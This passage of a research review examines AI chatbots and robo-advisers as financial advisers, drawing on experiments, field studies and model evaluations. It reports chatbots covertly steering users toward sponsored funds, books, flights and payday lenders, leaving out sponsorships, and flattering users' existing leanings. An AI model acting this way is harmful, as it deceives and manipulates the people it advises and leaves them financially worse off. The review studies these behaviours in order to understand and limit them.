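Investors noticed some difference. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who used the neutral chatbot rated their satisfaction with its advice at 4.08 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. With the bank's chatbot, the scores were 3.98 and 3.76. These gaps are too large to attribute to chance, but investors who were steered to the worse fund were still fairly satisfied.

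*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem without planting a bias. Participants made investment decisions with help from chatbots, some of which adapted their advice to the participant's preferences. The personalised advisers led to better decisions when they had understood those preferences correctly. Participants rated the chatbots positively on every question, but could not consistently tell good advisers from bad ones. The researchers conclude that inexperienced investors cannot be relied on to catch the model's mistakes.

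Financial knowledge gives people only weak protection against biased advice. In Greubel's experiment, the investors for whom fund B was better scored higher on financial literacy, and almost nine in ten of them chose correctly on their own. When the chatbot promoted the wrong fund, fewer than half of them chose correctly.

### Telling people about the conflict of interest

Investors who used the bank's chatbot were told that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. They were not told that the bonus was £2.50 or that it was for choosing the fund the chatbot promoted. The bank's chatbot had almost exactly the same influence as the neutral one, and none of the differences was larger than chance would produce. Greubel and colleagues had expected people to be more sceptical because of the conflict of interest.

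The disclosure left out the most useful fact, which was the fund that paid the bank. Investors who knew only that the bank had an interest could not tell whether the recommendation was good, since the chatbot promoted the better fund about half the time. If they had ignored the advice, they would have been in the same position as people choosing alone, 64% of whom were right, compared with 35% after bad advice and 90% after good advice. So even a warning that everyone heeded would have led some people to disregard a good recommendation.

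A test with more specific labels also had disappointing results. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly designated one in five books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, and others talked to one of five chatbots, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. One chatbot group saw a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label beside those books. In another group, the chatbot had instructions to hide its attempts at persuasion.

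| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book (%) | Spotted the promotion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Chatbot that persuaded | 61.2 | 17.9 |
| Chatbot that persuaded, with warning and labels | 55.5 | 35.1 |
| Chatbot that persuaded covertly | 40.7 | 9.5 |

The last column is an average score. If participants named books they thought the system had favoured, their score was the share of those books that were sponsored, and participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Participants chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with a chatbot that tried to persuade them as with the search page, while a chatbot that only put sponsored books first made no clear difference.

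The warning and labels lowered the share of participants who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. They may still have a larger effect, because the margin of error also allows for a drop of around 12 points. Even then, about half of participants would choose a sponsored book, compared with one in five if they picked at random.

The chatbots' methods help to explain this. They wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another one. They also added caveats to the books that were not sponsored or described them flatly, and conversations where they did this more were more likely to end in a sponsored choice. Labels did not change any of these methods. A saver who sees a label beside one fund learns that somebody paid to promote it, but has no reason to suspect the lukewarm paragraph about the other fund.

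The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its persuasion, because it had to give up some of its techniques, but people still chose the options it promoted twice as often as they would have by picking at random. Very few of them could tell they were being steered. A dishonest firm may therefore do better with hidden persuasion than with open persuasion, particularly if its customers come back often.

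Salvi's participants may have lost nothing by choosing a sponsored book, since sponsorship doesn't make a book worse. When they could swap their book for a dollar, the persuaded participants kept it about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used a persuading chatbot, including the group that had seen labels all along. That group apparently learned something from the full explanation that it hadn't learned from the labels. Salvi and colleagues do not know whether the results extend to financial products. Greubel's experiment suggests that they do, at least for small sums, and the people who followed the promotion in that experiment were measurably worse off.

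*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) is more encouraging about disclosure. It describes a preregistered study in Britain in which a chatbot tried to change people's opinions. Some participants learned only that they were talking to an AI, which is roughly what European law now requires, while others learned that it intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. A message about what the chatbot is trying to do may put people on guard more than a label on a product does. But Salvi's participants also read a warning about promotion, so it is not clear which difference between the two experiments matters. The British study was not about financial decisions, in which a warned customer still has to work out which product is better.

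### Chatbots with a commercial hint

Greubel and Salvi gave their chatbots firm orders to promote something. A company might only hint at its preferences and leave the chatbot to balance them against the customer's. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 23 models, without human participants, in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a site that earned commission from some airlines, and was given a suggestion to favour them. It had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a comparable one at about half the price.

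Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Among recent models, the average rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

The answers contained no false statements about either flight, so a customer who checked the facts would have found no errors. But when a customer had asked for the cheaper airline and the model brought up the sponsored one, GPT-5.1 left out the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Opus in 98%.

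In the test closest to personal finance, a customer needed money and the sponsors included payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender 71% of the time. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download and run. The OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials and the others in 958 of 1,000. The count relied on a search for lenders' names and similar phrases, so it may include a few answers that warned against them, though a hand check of 30 answers suggested that these were rare. The model's instructions explicitly told it to promote the sponsors.

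These tests show what models do when a company gives them a reason to favour a product, but not how often companies do so. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, but showing an advert separately from an answer is different from biasing the answer. Developers have released newer models since these tests, and the 23 models tested varied so widely that one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

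### Advice that agrees with the user

A chatbot can favour what the user already thinks even when no one is paying for the bias. Ross and colleagues suspected that this sycophancy was one reason their ordinary chatbot failed to correct false beliefs about money. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already leaned.

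The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of thirty. The financial ones included dividing money between a savings account and a share fund, taking cash now or slightly more in a week, and working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chatbot, after a chat of up to four minutes with an ordinary one, or after a chat with a version instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

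The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought people leaning in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them. The effect was no different for financial decisions than for other decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

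With the more flattering version, 77% of the considerations supported the participant's leaning, and the gap no longer shrank detectably, nor did it grow. Conlon and Schwardmann think people still learn something from the facts in a flattering answer because they expect some flattery and allow for it, but they don't allow for more than they are used to. In line with this, weekly users of AI moved closer together than people who used it less.

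A user can correct for flattery more easily than for a hidden commission, because she knows which way she was leaning when she typed the question but not which fund pays the bank. This may be why people coped with a biased adviser in one experiment but not in the other, although the researchers have not compared the two kinds of bias directly.

People's answers can also move closer together without improving. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. But on a question such as how much to hold in shares, a cautious saver who needs her money soon and a bold one who can wait thirty years may both be leaning the right way, and a chatbot that draws their answers together could harm both.

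Other research is less reassuring about flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2026) reports that sycophantic AI made people who discussed real personal conflicts with it more certain that they were right and more eager to keep using it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this work compared a more flattering AI with a less flattering one, so it doesn't show whether people would have been better off with no AI. People also have fewer hard facts to check flattery against in a quarrel than when dealing with a tax bill.

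### What might work better than a warning

Maier, Sopa and colleagues tested short requests that customers could add to the flight task themselves. The most effective was to ask the model to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With this request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser worked less well and left the rate at 20% in the open models.

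The successful request asked for neutrality and also told the model how to choose. That works when the cheapest option is best and the price is a single number. Greubel's investors would have seen a neutral table with fees of 2 units and 9% in one row and 6 units and 3% in the other. A customer who asked for the lowest management fee would have picked B even when A was better. To find the better option, she would have had to ask for the total cost at her own investment amount. People also have to suspect a problem before they ask, and Maier, Sopa and colleagues doubt that someone desperate for a loan would compare products at all.

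A company can instruct its chatbot to put the customer first, but Wu and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. Most models shifted in the intended direction, though some did so only partly. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. A firm relying on such an instruction would need to test its effect.

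Greubel and colleagues propose checking the recommendations themselves with what they call a dominance screen. If two available products offer the same benefits and one leaves the customer with less whatever happens, the firm should not recommend the worse one unless it records something about the customer that reverses the ranking. Software could apply the screen to every conversation, whether or not the customer noticed anything. In their experiment, it would have blocked every piece of bad advice, provided it took account of the sum invested, since each fund was better for some people.

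However, the screen would miss most bad financial advice. Telling a saver to put 60% of her money in shares when 30% would suit her doesn't violate dominance, because shares might do well. Neither does selling her a fund that is merely expensive for what it holds. A firm could also avoid the screen by offering only one fund on each index, or by changing a fund slightly so that its holdings differ from those of the cheaper one.

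Greubel and colleagues also suggest that unusually low satisfaction could trigger an audit. In their experiment, bad advice lowered the average satisfaction score by a third of a point or less, so a firm would need many ratings of the same kind of recommendation to see the difference. If its chatbot gave everyone equally bad advice, the firm would have no ratings of better advice for comparison.

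Salvi and colleagues go further and propose separating the part of a system that recommends products from the part that earns money from them. They also suggest independent audits of companies' instructions to their chatbots, and limits on the chatbots' persuasive techniques. An auditor who read only the conversations could easily miss the bias, because any one of them may look like a reasonable opinion about a book or a fund. The bias becomes visible when many customers with different needs receive the same recommendation, but each customer sees only their own conversations.

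## Field studies of bank and robo-adviser customers

Researchers who work with banks and investment firms can observe customers making real decisions, sometimes for years and with their own savings. Most of these studies cover software that predates ChatGPT. The closest test of a human in the loop, meaning a person who reviews or decides before the AI's output takes effect, comes from a German bank.

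### A banker with the final say

In 2021, Cathy Yang, Kevin Bauer, Xitong Li and Oliver Hinz worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Such loans pay high interest, but the investor loses money if the borrower defaults. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (*Management Science*, 2026) describes how the researchers produced investment advice and tested it on customers.

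Researchers trained a model on about 1.06 million past loans from an online lending platform, using seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income and job. The model correctly predicted whether the borrower would default for 73% of the loans not used in training. It rated each loan's risk on seven levels and recommended investing if the expected payoff was higher than that of keeping the money.

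Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the model's risk ratings and assessed the loans again. They could earn €10 for a correct recommendation. Their recommendations matched the model's about 59% of the time before they saw the ratings and 70% afterwards. The bankers therefore took the AI into account without simply copying it.

The bankers' final recommendations were three percentage points less accurate than the model's. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not reduce the quality of the advice, because the difference could be due to chance. But with so few bankers, the result is also compatible with a loss of about eight points.

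The researchers then chose ten loans to offer to customers. For each loan, the banker's advice was the most common final recommendation among the bankers who had assessed it. The model and the bankers disagreed about whether to invest in two of the loans, and each was right once. Both were right about seven of the other eight.

### What the branch customers did

Research assistants recruited 137 customers in two branches in October and November 2021. Each customer received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. At least one participant in ten would receive the real payout from one of their decisions. The analysis covers the 130 participants who did not give the same answer for every loan.

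After their first decisions, customers received written advice and decided again. The researchers randomly assigned them to be told that the advice came from an AI (45 customers), a bank manager who had worked with an AI (42), or a bank manager (43). The last two groups got identical recommendations, and no customer met the bank manager.

Yang and colleagues measured alignment, the share of final decisions that matched the recommendation, because weight of advice does not suit a yes-or-no decision. Alignment was 15.5 points higher when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI worked alone, with a margin of error of about nine points.

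That estimate compares customers who saw the same advice on the same loan. This effectively limits it to four of the ten loans, because the AI and the banker gave different risk ratings on the other six. The table shows the percentage of decisions on those four loans that matched the advice.

| | AI alone | Banker with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First decision, before the advice | 69 | 66 |
| Final decision, after the advice | 68 | 79 |

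On these loans, advice from the AI alone did not increase overall agreement with the recommendation, but the same advice with a banker involved raised agreement by 14 points.

The banker's involvement made more difference for loans the adviser rated as risky (21 points) than for safer ones (9 points, which could be chance). The gap between the two effects could also be chance, given the margins of error, and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

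They also report that final payoffs were 45% higher with the banker's involvement, and that the whole gain came from the riskier loans. The 45% is based on an average of logarithms, not euros, so losing the full €100 counts far more heavily than failing to double it. Changing about eight decisions in every hundred from a loan that defaulted to keeping the €100 would produce an effect of this size, and would raise the average payoff by about €8 per decision.

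The design made a gain almost certain because the recommendation was right on all four loans used for the estimate. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a banker's name also leads people to follow wrong advice.

Across all ten loans, the advice did not increase customers' average payoff. Their first decisions would have paid about €115 per loan, and their final decisions about €111. The advice led customers to avoid two loans that defaulted, but also one that would have turned €100 into €231.

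### Reassurance or belief in better advice

Yang and colleagues think the banker's involvement reassured customers rather than convincing them that the advice was more accurate. If customers had believed that a banker and an AI together do better than either alone, they should have followed the pair more than a banker alone. They followed the pair about five points less, though that difference could be chance. The effect was also larger for risky loans, which fits a theory of persuasion that unsure people rely more on cues such as who is speaking and less on the content.

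A follow-up experiment in 2024 tested the explanation more directly. It recruited 100 German speakers online and analysed data from 87. They received identical advice on the same ten loans, either from an AI or from a banker who had used one. Everyone learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. The banker's involvement raised alignment by 7 points. Participants' earlier beliefs about each adviser's accuracy did not predict whether they followed the advice. Among people who were unsure of their own decisions, the banker increased emotional trust, meaning how comfortable and content they felt about relying on the adviser.

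The evidence for reassurance is weaker than this account suggests. The comparison between the two banker labels is only evidence against a belief in teamwork. Customers in both banker groups could also have followed the advice because they thought bankers were better than AI. The online participants thought the opposite, expecting bankers to be right 65% of the time and AI 69%, but they were younger than the bank's customers, who joined the study while visiting a branch.

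Both banker descriptions, but not the AI description, also included a promise that the manager's commission gave him or her no incentive to mislead the customer. Customers may have followed the bankers because of this promise rather than a feeling about the adviser. The effect was less than half as large in the online experiment, which left out the promise, though the drop could be due to chance.

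Online participants also expected a banker with AI to be right 76% of the time, seven percentage points more than they expected of an AI alone. The researchers told them the true figure before they made their final decisions, but people do not always change their beliefs after a correction.

Emotional trust explains little of the effect of the banker's involvement, which fell only from 7.1 to 5.9 points when Yang and colleagues took that trust into account. The measure of emotional trust also overlaps with belief that the advice is good, because someone who thinks an adviser is competent will usually feel comfortable relying on it. Yang and colleagues asked about competence too, but their questions were too inconsistent with one another to test well whether that belief explains the effect.

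In both experiments, people followed an AI's advice more when a banker had the final say, so this finding is fairly solid. Reassurance is a plausible reason, but other explanations are possible.

### A human who adds comfort but no accuracy

A banker can make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. As with the fuller displays in the used-car experiment, this helps people only while the advice is right more than half the time. Suppose the banker's name leads 15 more customers in every 100 to follow the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Those 100 customers would make six more right decisions overall if 70% of the advice is right, but three fewer if only 40% is. The effect would be the same if the banker approved everything without reading it. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk and recommend that firms keep monitoring the quality of advice that a person has approved.

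The bankers in this study had little chance to improve the advice, because they saw only the seven facts that the model had already used. An adviser who talks to the saver with £10,000 could ask what she plans to buy this year and learn about the car. A bank could therefore check whether human review is useful by measuring how often reviewers change the AI's answer and how often those changes are right. Customers would not see these figures, only a reassurance that a person was involved.

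The video calls in the experiment by Breuer and colleagues suggest that a live conversation may also have a different effect from a written label.

### Who joined robo-advisers and who gained

Robo-advisers provide a longer record of people using algorithms with their own money. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019) studied a service that suggested a mix of shares and left investors to place the trades. Investors who used the service were similar to those who didn't in age and other demographic characteristics, but they traded more and had more money invested.

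The gains depended on how people had invested before. Those with few holdings bought more shares, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Investors who already spread their money widely had somewhat less volatile portfolios afterward but also traded more, which can be costly. A conference version, *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (2018), reports that people who had held fewer than five stocks gained, while the tool barely changed diversification for those with more than ten.

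D'Acunto and colleagues also found that users chased recent trends less and showed less of the disposition effect, the habit of selling investments that have risen and keeping those that have fallen.

Later services placed the trades themselves. In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) followed more than 55,000 people who had managed their own investments before joining a service from Vanguard, a large American fund company, between 2015 and 2017. An algorithm chose each portfolio, and a human adviser explained the plan before the customer accepted it. The median customer had about $408,000 invested.

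| Average customer | Before joining | After joining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of money in index funds | 46% | 81% |
| Share in international funds | 11% | 31% |
| Share in stocks | 56% | 59% |
| Share in bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Share in cash | 19% | 2% |
| Annual fund charges | 0.23% | 0.10% |

Overall risk fell by about 16%, while expected returns fell only slightly. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return above a safe rate per unit of risk, rose by 16%. In this service, the customers who gained most had previously held few stocks, international funds or index funds. They were also the most likely to join and the least likely to leave.

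Customers paid more overall, even though their fund charges fell. The service cost up to 0.30% a year on top of the funds' own fees, so a typical customer went from paying about 0.23% to about 0.40%. On the median portfolio, that is nearly $700 more each year. In return, customers spent about six fewer hours a year managing investments, a time saving that Rossi and Utkus value at $450. Customers also got the better mix of investments and access to an adviser.

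The fall in cash from 19% to 2% would suit someone with savings elsewhere. The researchers could see only the money customers held with Vanguard, so they cannot tell how many were like the saver who needs £5,000 in March.

*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) describes a French robo-adviser for workplace savings schemes that proposed a portfolio and alerted savers when their holdings drifted too far from the target. Savers had the final say and could follow or ignore the alerts. *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Bianchi, reports results for about 18,000 subscribers and 20,000 people who looked at the service and declined it.

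Subscribers logged in more often, adjusted their portfolios more and earned higher returns. When the researchers simulated a version that made every adjustment automatically, it performed only slightly better than the real one, which left the final decision to savers.

Rossi and Utkus instead conclude from their results that advice works best when the service carries it out automatically, and cite an earlier German study in which very few households followed unbiased advice. The French savers had chosen to subscribe to an alert service, so they were probably more willing to act on advice than the German households. Full automation may matter most for people who would otherwise do nothing.

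### What a good adviser adds to an automated portfolio

When software chooses the investments, a human adviser can still explain them and keep in touch with the client. *Human Financial Advice in the Age of Automation* (Greig, Ramadorai and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of this contact at a large American robo-adviser between 2014 and 2018. Clients were 64 years old on average and had about $758,000 invested.

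The service assigned new clients to advisers who were free and had room for more, regardless of how good the advisers were. Because this made the assignment close to random, Greig and colleagues could use it to compare advisers. For each client, they calculated what share of the adviser's other clients had stayed with the service, then divided advisers into a high-retention half and a low-retention half. The adviser had no detectable effect on a client's portfolio or returns, so any difference in who stayed came from something other than these.

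After three years, 90.6% of clients with high-retention advisers were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of other clients. At any given time, clients of high-retention advisers were about 25% less likely to quit.

High-retention advisers spent 133 minutes a year with their clients, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers. The extra time came from meetings the advisers arranged beyond the check-ins the company required. Clients of high-retention advisers spent less time looking for information on the service's website. Clients who left low-retention advisers more often said that they wanted to manage their own money or disagreed with the investment approach, while those who left high-retention advisers more often mentioned costs and performance.

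Greig and colleagues then built a mathematical model of how clients learn about the service and decide whether to stay. They estimate that clients of high-retention advisers started out as confident in the service as if they had seen 20 years of its results, compared with 12 years for other clients. They also estimate that a high-retention adviser gave clients a benefit, apart from returns, equal to an extra 0.3% a year, which is about what the service cost.

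These estimates treat staying as a sign that clients valued the service. Since the portfolios were the same, a client with 20 years' worth of confidence had no better evidence about returns than one with 12 years' worth. An adviser who was equally good at keeping clients in an overpriced service would look just as valuable by this method. Staying was probably reasonable for most of these clients, because the funds charged only about 0.09% a year. But 97% of their money was in the provider's own products, and a firm with expensive funds would have even more reason to employ advisers who are good at keeping clients.

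The study compares advisers with one another and includes no clients without an adviser, so it cannot show the value of human contact compared with software alone.

### When markets fall

Customers of real services reacted much less to an adviser's failures than people in laboratory studies, who often stopped trusting or following an adviser almost as soon as they saw it fail. Among clients of low-retention advisers in the American study, the share who quit in a month rose from about 0.45% after a month of gains to 0.58% after a month of losses.

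Clients of high-retention advisers quit at a rate of just under 0.35% a month, whether the previous month had been good or bad. But clients whose average return since joining was negative quit at a higher monthly rate, by 41% with low-retention advisers and 30% with high-retention ones.

The timing of contact seems to have mattered. In good markets, high-retention advisers met their clients more often than other advisers did. In bad markets, low-retention advisers had more contact with their clients than other advisers did, but still lost more of them. Greig and colleagues conclude that building clients' confidence beforehand works better than reassuring them after a loss. Advisers may differ in other ways too, so the records do not prove that the extra meetings made clients stay.

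Staying with a service is easier than following its instructions in a falling market. According to TSE, the French savers were significantly less likely to act on the robo-adviser's alerts when share prices were falling. Suppose the saver with £10,000 had agreed to hold 60% in shares and 40% in cash, and shares then fell by 30%. Her £6,000 in shares would be worth £4,200, or 51% of her remaining £8,200. To return to 60%, she would have to move £720 from cash into the fund that had just lost £1,800.

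An AI that acts alone within rules would make that purchase without asking. That is the strongest practical argument for delegation in the field evidence, but it holds only if 60% was the right target. If she needed the money in the spring, she would have been right to ignore the alert. The French records show whether people followed the robot, but not whether their circumstances had changed.

The market falls in these studies also provide little evidence of how customers would behave in a long crisis. American share prices mostly rose between 2014 and 2018, and the French study ended in 2021.

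### Customers who chose for themselves

These customers chose to join a robo-adviser, which complicates any comparison with people who did not. Someone who decides to take her finances seriously may sign up for a service, log in more often and stop buying risky shares. Her portfolio would then improve even if the service did nothing. D'Acunto and colleagues found that users already had more money and traded more than non-users, and the two groups may also differ in ways that account records don't show.

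Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal. They note that the algorithm made the changes to customers' portfolios, so the service itself is the most plausible explanation for the shift to index funds. That argument is convincing about what customers held but weaker about how much they gained from the service, because some might have moved into index funds anyway. In the French study, people who considered the service and declined it are a better comparison group than the general public, but they had a reason for declining, so they may also differ from those who accepted.

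Account records also don't measure trust. A customer may have stayed because she trusted the service, because leaving was a nuisance, or because she had forgotten about it. The customers in the American studies were much richer than the saver with £10,000 and had spent years managing investments. Many people like them accepted automation when a known firm ran it, the portfolio was simple, and a person explained it, but this is not evidence that they would accept the same from a general-purpose chatbot.

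Firms also decide who can study their data. Stephen Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Fiona Greig works there. Employees understand the service well, but a company is unlikely to share its records if it expects the findings to embarrass it.

### Chatbots in live services

There is still little field evidence on chatbots. One study uses real questions that stock market investors asked a generative AI. According to its researchers' summary for HEC Paris, a French business school, investors moved from broad questions to more specific ones and used the AI to fill gaps in what companies had told them. Some benefited more than others, and people may learn with practice.

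The study also found that investors often asked many questions about a company when its shares were being heavily traded. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, told CUHK Business School in Hong Kong that the AI mostly reflects the market's existing mood. Wu added that if many users act on the same answers, their buying could push a price up. This matters for trust because an investor may mistake other people's enthusiasm for an independent opinion.

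Those records show what investors asked, but not whether the answers made them better off. Taha Choukhmane, a finance professor at MIT, told MIT Sloan while discussing his own research that "we know very little" about what financial advice Americans get from AI and whether they act on it. Firms have gone ahead without that evidence. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the German bank Scalable Capital had begun letting customers place trades through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

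Researchers have registered experiments that would avoid the problem of customers choosing whether to use AI. *Leveraging Technology to Enhance Access to Financial Advice*, a trial led from HEC Montréal, randomly gives some Canadian financial planners a generative AI tool for advising hypothetical clients, then studies consumers' investment decisions. It was due to finish at the end of December 2026. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* recruits investors from an online community to test whether AI can stop them holding on to losing investments. Neither had posted results by early December 2026.

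## Tests of how good the advice is

Experiments and account records show when people accept an AI's advice, but whether they should depends on how good the advice is. Researchers can test its quality without customers by asking the models financial questions and grading the answers, though they first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

Economists compare the advice with what a theory of saving and investing would recommend, as Taha Choukhmane's team at MIT did with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Others compare it with what professionals recommend. Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy gave AI models and 190 human advisers the same ten clients. Answers to questions about rules and prices can be checked against the facts. In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? asked AI tools how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings and investment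 accounts, although the real allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot missed the deliberate error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

The answer about the ISA is either right or wrong under the tax rules, but those rules don't determine how much of the saver's £10,000 should go into shares. Theory can be used to calculate an amount, but the result depends on assumptions about what she wants. A professional will also recommend an amount, and may be mistaken.

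### Compared with economic theory

Life cycle theory assumes that people want a fairly steady standard of living. They should therefore save while they earn, keep a reserve for bad years and spend their savings in retirement. They should hold shares through a broad fund, and hold fewer later in life, when they have fewer years of wages ahead.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated what would happen to people who followed a chatbot's advice all their lives. They first asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and ask one question about spending and one about investing, as they would when typing to a chatbot, and 952 gave usable answers. The team then simulated 1,000 lives, starting at age 22 and ending by 90. For each year of each life, software picked the text of someone of similar age, income and employment, replaced the writer's figures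 with the simulated person's, and sent it to GPT-5.2. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converted the reply into dollar amounts. The simulated person followed the advice exactly, and chance then determined the next year's pay, job and investment returns.

The advice would bring most people closer to the theory. Respondents held about 30% of their wealth in shares on average, and a third owned none. In every age group, more than a fifth had less than $10,000. If respondents followed GPT-5.2's advice every year, nearly all would own shares, and nearly all would have more than $10,000 by age 30. On average, they would hold about 65% of their wealth in shares, almost entirely through broad funds, with a lower percentage after about age 45. Following the advice for a single year would raise the proportion who own shares by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

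The finer details fit the theory less well. Choukhmane and colleagues worked out what preferences a person would need for GPT-5.2's advice to be ideal. One is the discount factor, the value of enjoyment next year relative to the same enjoyment now, which is normally a little below 1 because people are impatient. The advice implied 1.034, as if people cared more about next year than about this one. GPT-5.2 therefore told people to save more than is easy to justify under the theory. The researchers suggest, as a possible defence, that people often fall short of their savings targets, so a high target may lead them to save about the right amount, though anyone who followed the advice exactly would save too much.

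GPT-5.2 also handled bad years poorly. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice cut their spending by about as much, even though they had saved for such an event. In retirement, over 98% of recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, which follows a popular rule of thumb. The model gave advice on where to put new savings but seldom recommended adjusting existing holdings, so people's portfolios became riskier whenever shares rose.

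The researchers then wrote a better question themselves, listing the person's full finances, stating assumptions about returns and taxes, and telling GPT-5.2 to act as a professional trained in life cycle planning. The implied discount factor fell to 0.99. Spending after a job loss fell less and recovered sooner, but the advice still left out rebalancing existing holdings.

Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, and GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, produced similar patterns, with implied discount factors of 1.054 and 1.032. The simulation covers only spending, saving and investing, so it does not test advice on debts, insurance or mortgages.

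### What the user writes

The respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% gave an amount in dollars. To see how much the way people ask matters, Choukhmane and colleagues reran the simulation with one group's questions at a time, keeping luck in jobs and markets the same.

| Questions written by | Compared with those written by | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
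| Women | Men | $60,000 lower | 2.9 points less in shares |
| People who got a financial literacy question wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower | 1.6 points less in shares |
| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower | 4.3% less in accumulated savings |

These gaps, of 4% to 6% of wealth, do not show that the higher figure is better, since someone who writes about her debts and her wish for safe investments may have good reasons to hold fewer shares. A difference that comes from the model alone is harder to defend. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the questions that did not reveal the writer's gender. Women's questions with a female label received advice to put 1.5 points less into broad share funds that year than men's questions with a male label. About two-thirds of the gap came from the wording of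 the questions and one-third from the label. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

Earlier work gives mixed results on gender. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) tested the portfolios that 32 models recommended for 64 investor profiles and found no evidence of gender discrimination. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Foltyn and Olsson that found a 1.8-point gap across 33 models. A study with fewer cases could miss an effect as small as the half-point one in the Choukhmane experiment.

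Chance affects any single answer more than gender does. When the researchers sent the same question to GPT-5.2 five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically varied by 6.5 percentage points either way, and recommended yearly spending by $3,220. Over the years, this random variation partly cancels out, but a consistent bias in one direction adds up.

### Stated risk tolerance and little else

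An adviser should also take account of the facts a client does provide. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether four OpenAI models do so. They invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debts, dependants, investment timeline and other respects, and asked each model to divide each client's money among 20 investment products. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict the AI's choices and measured how much each fact about the client contributed to the predictions.

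The table gives the percentage of this predictive weight that came from the client's stated risk tolerance.

| Model | Shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88 | 81 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69 | 62 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 63 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55 | 51 | 52 |

Ross and Lo call this pattern heuristic collapse, meaning that a decision with many inputs ends up depending on only one or two. To measure it, they square each fact's proportion of the weight and add the squares. A score of 1 means that a single fact decides everything. GPT-4o's choices about shares scored 0.78, nearly all of it from risk tolerance, which had 88% of the weight (0.88² ≈ 0.77).

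GPT-5.4 drew on more of the client's circumstances than GPT-4o, yet its portfolios were more alike from one client to the next. With web search, the models spread the money more widely, but the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios became even more alike. The models almost never searched unless the instructions required it.

Fieberg and colleagues found the same dependence on risk tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. The disagreement turns on what the theory assumes. In the simplest version, which the economist Robert Merton published in 1969, the best proportion to hold in shares is

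(expected return on shares − safe return) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of share returns)

Risk aversion is the only personal fact in the formula. If shares are likely to return five percentage points a year more than cash, with a standard deviation of 18 points, someone with a risk aversion of 3 should hold about 51% in shares, and someone with a risk aversion of 6 about 26%. The formula leaves out wages, debts and planned purchases, so two people with the same risk aversion can need very different portfolios.

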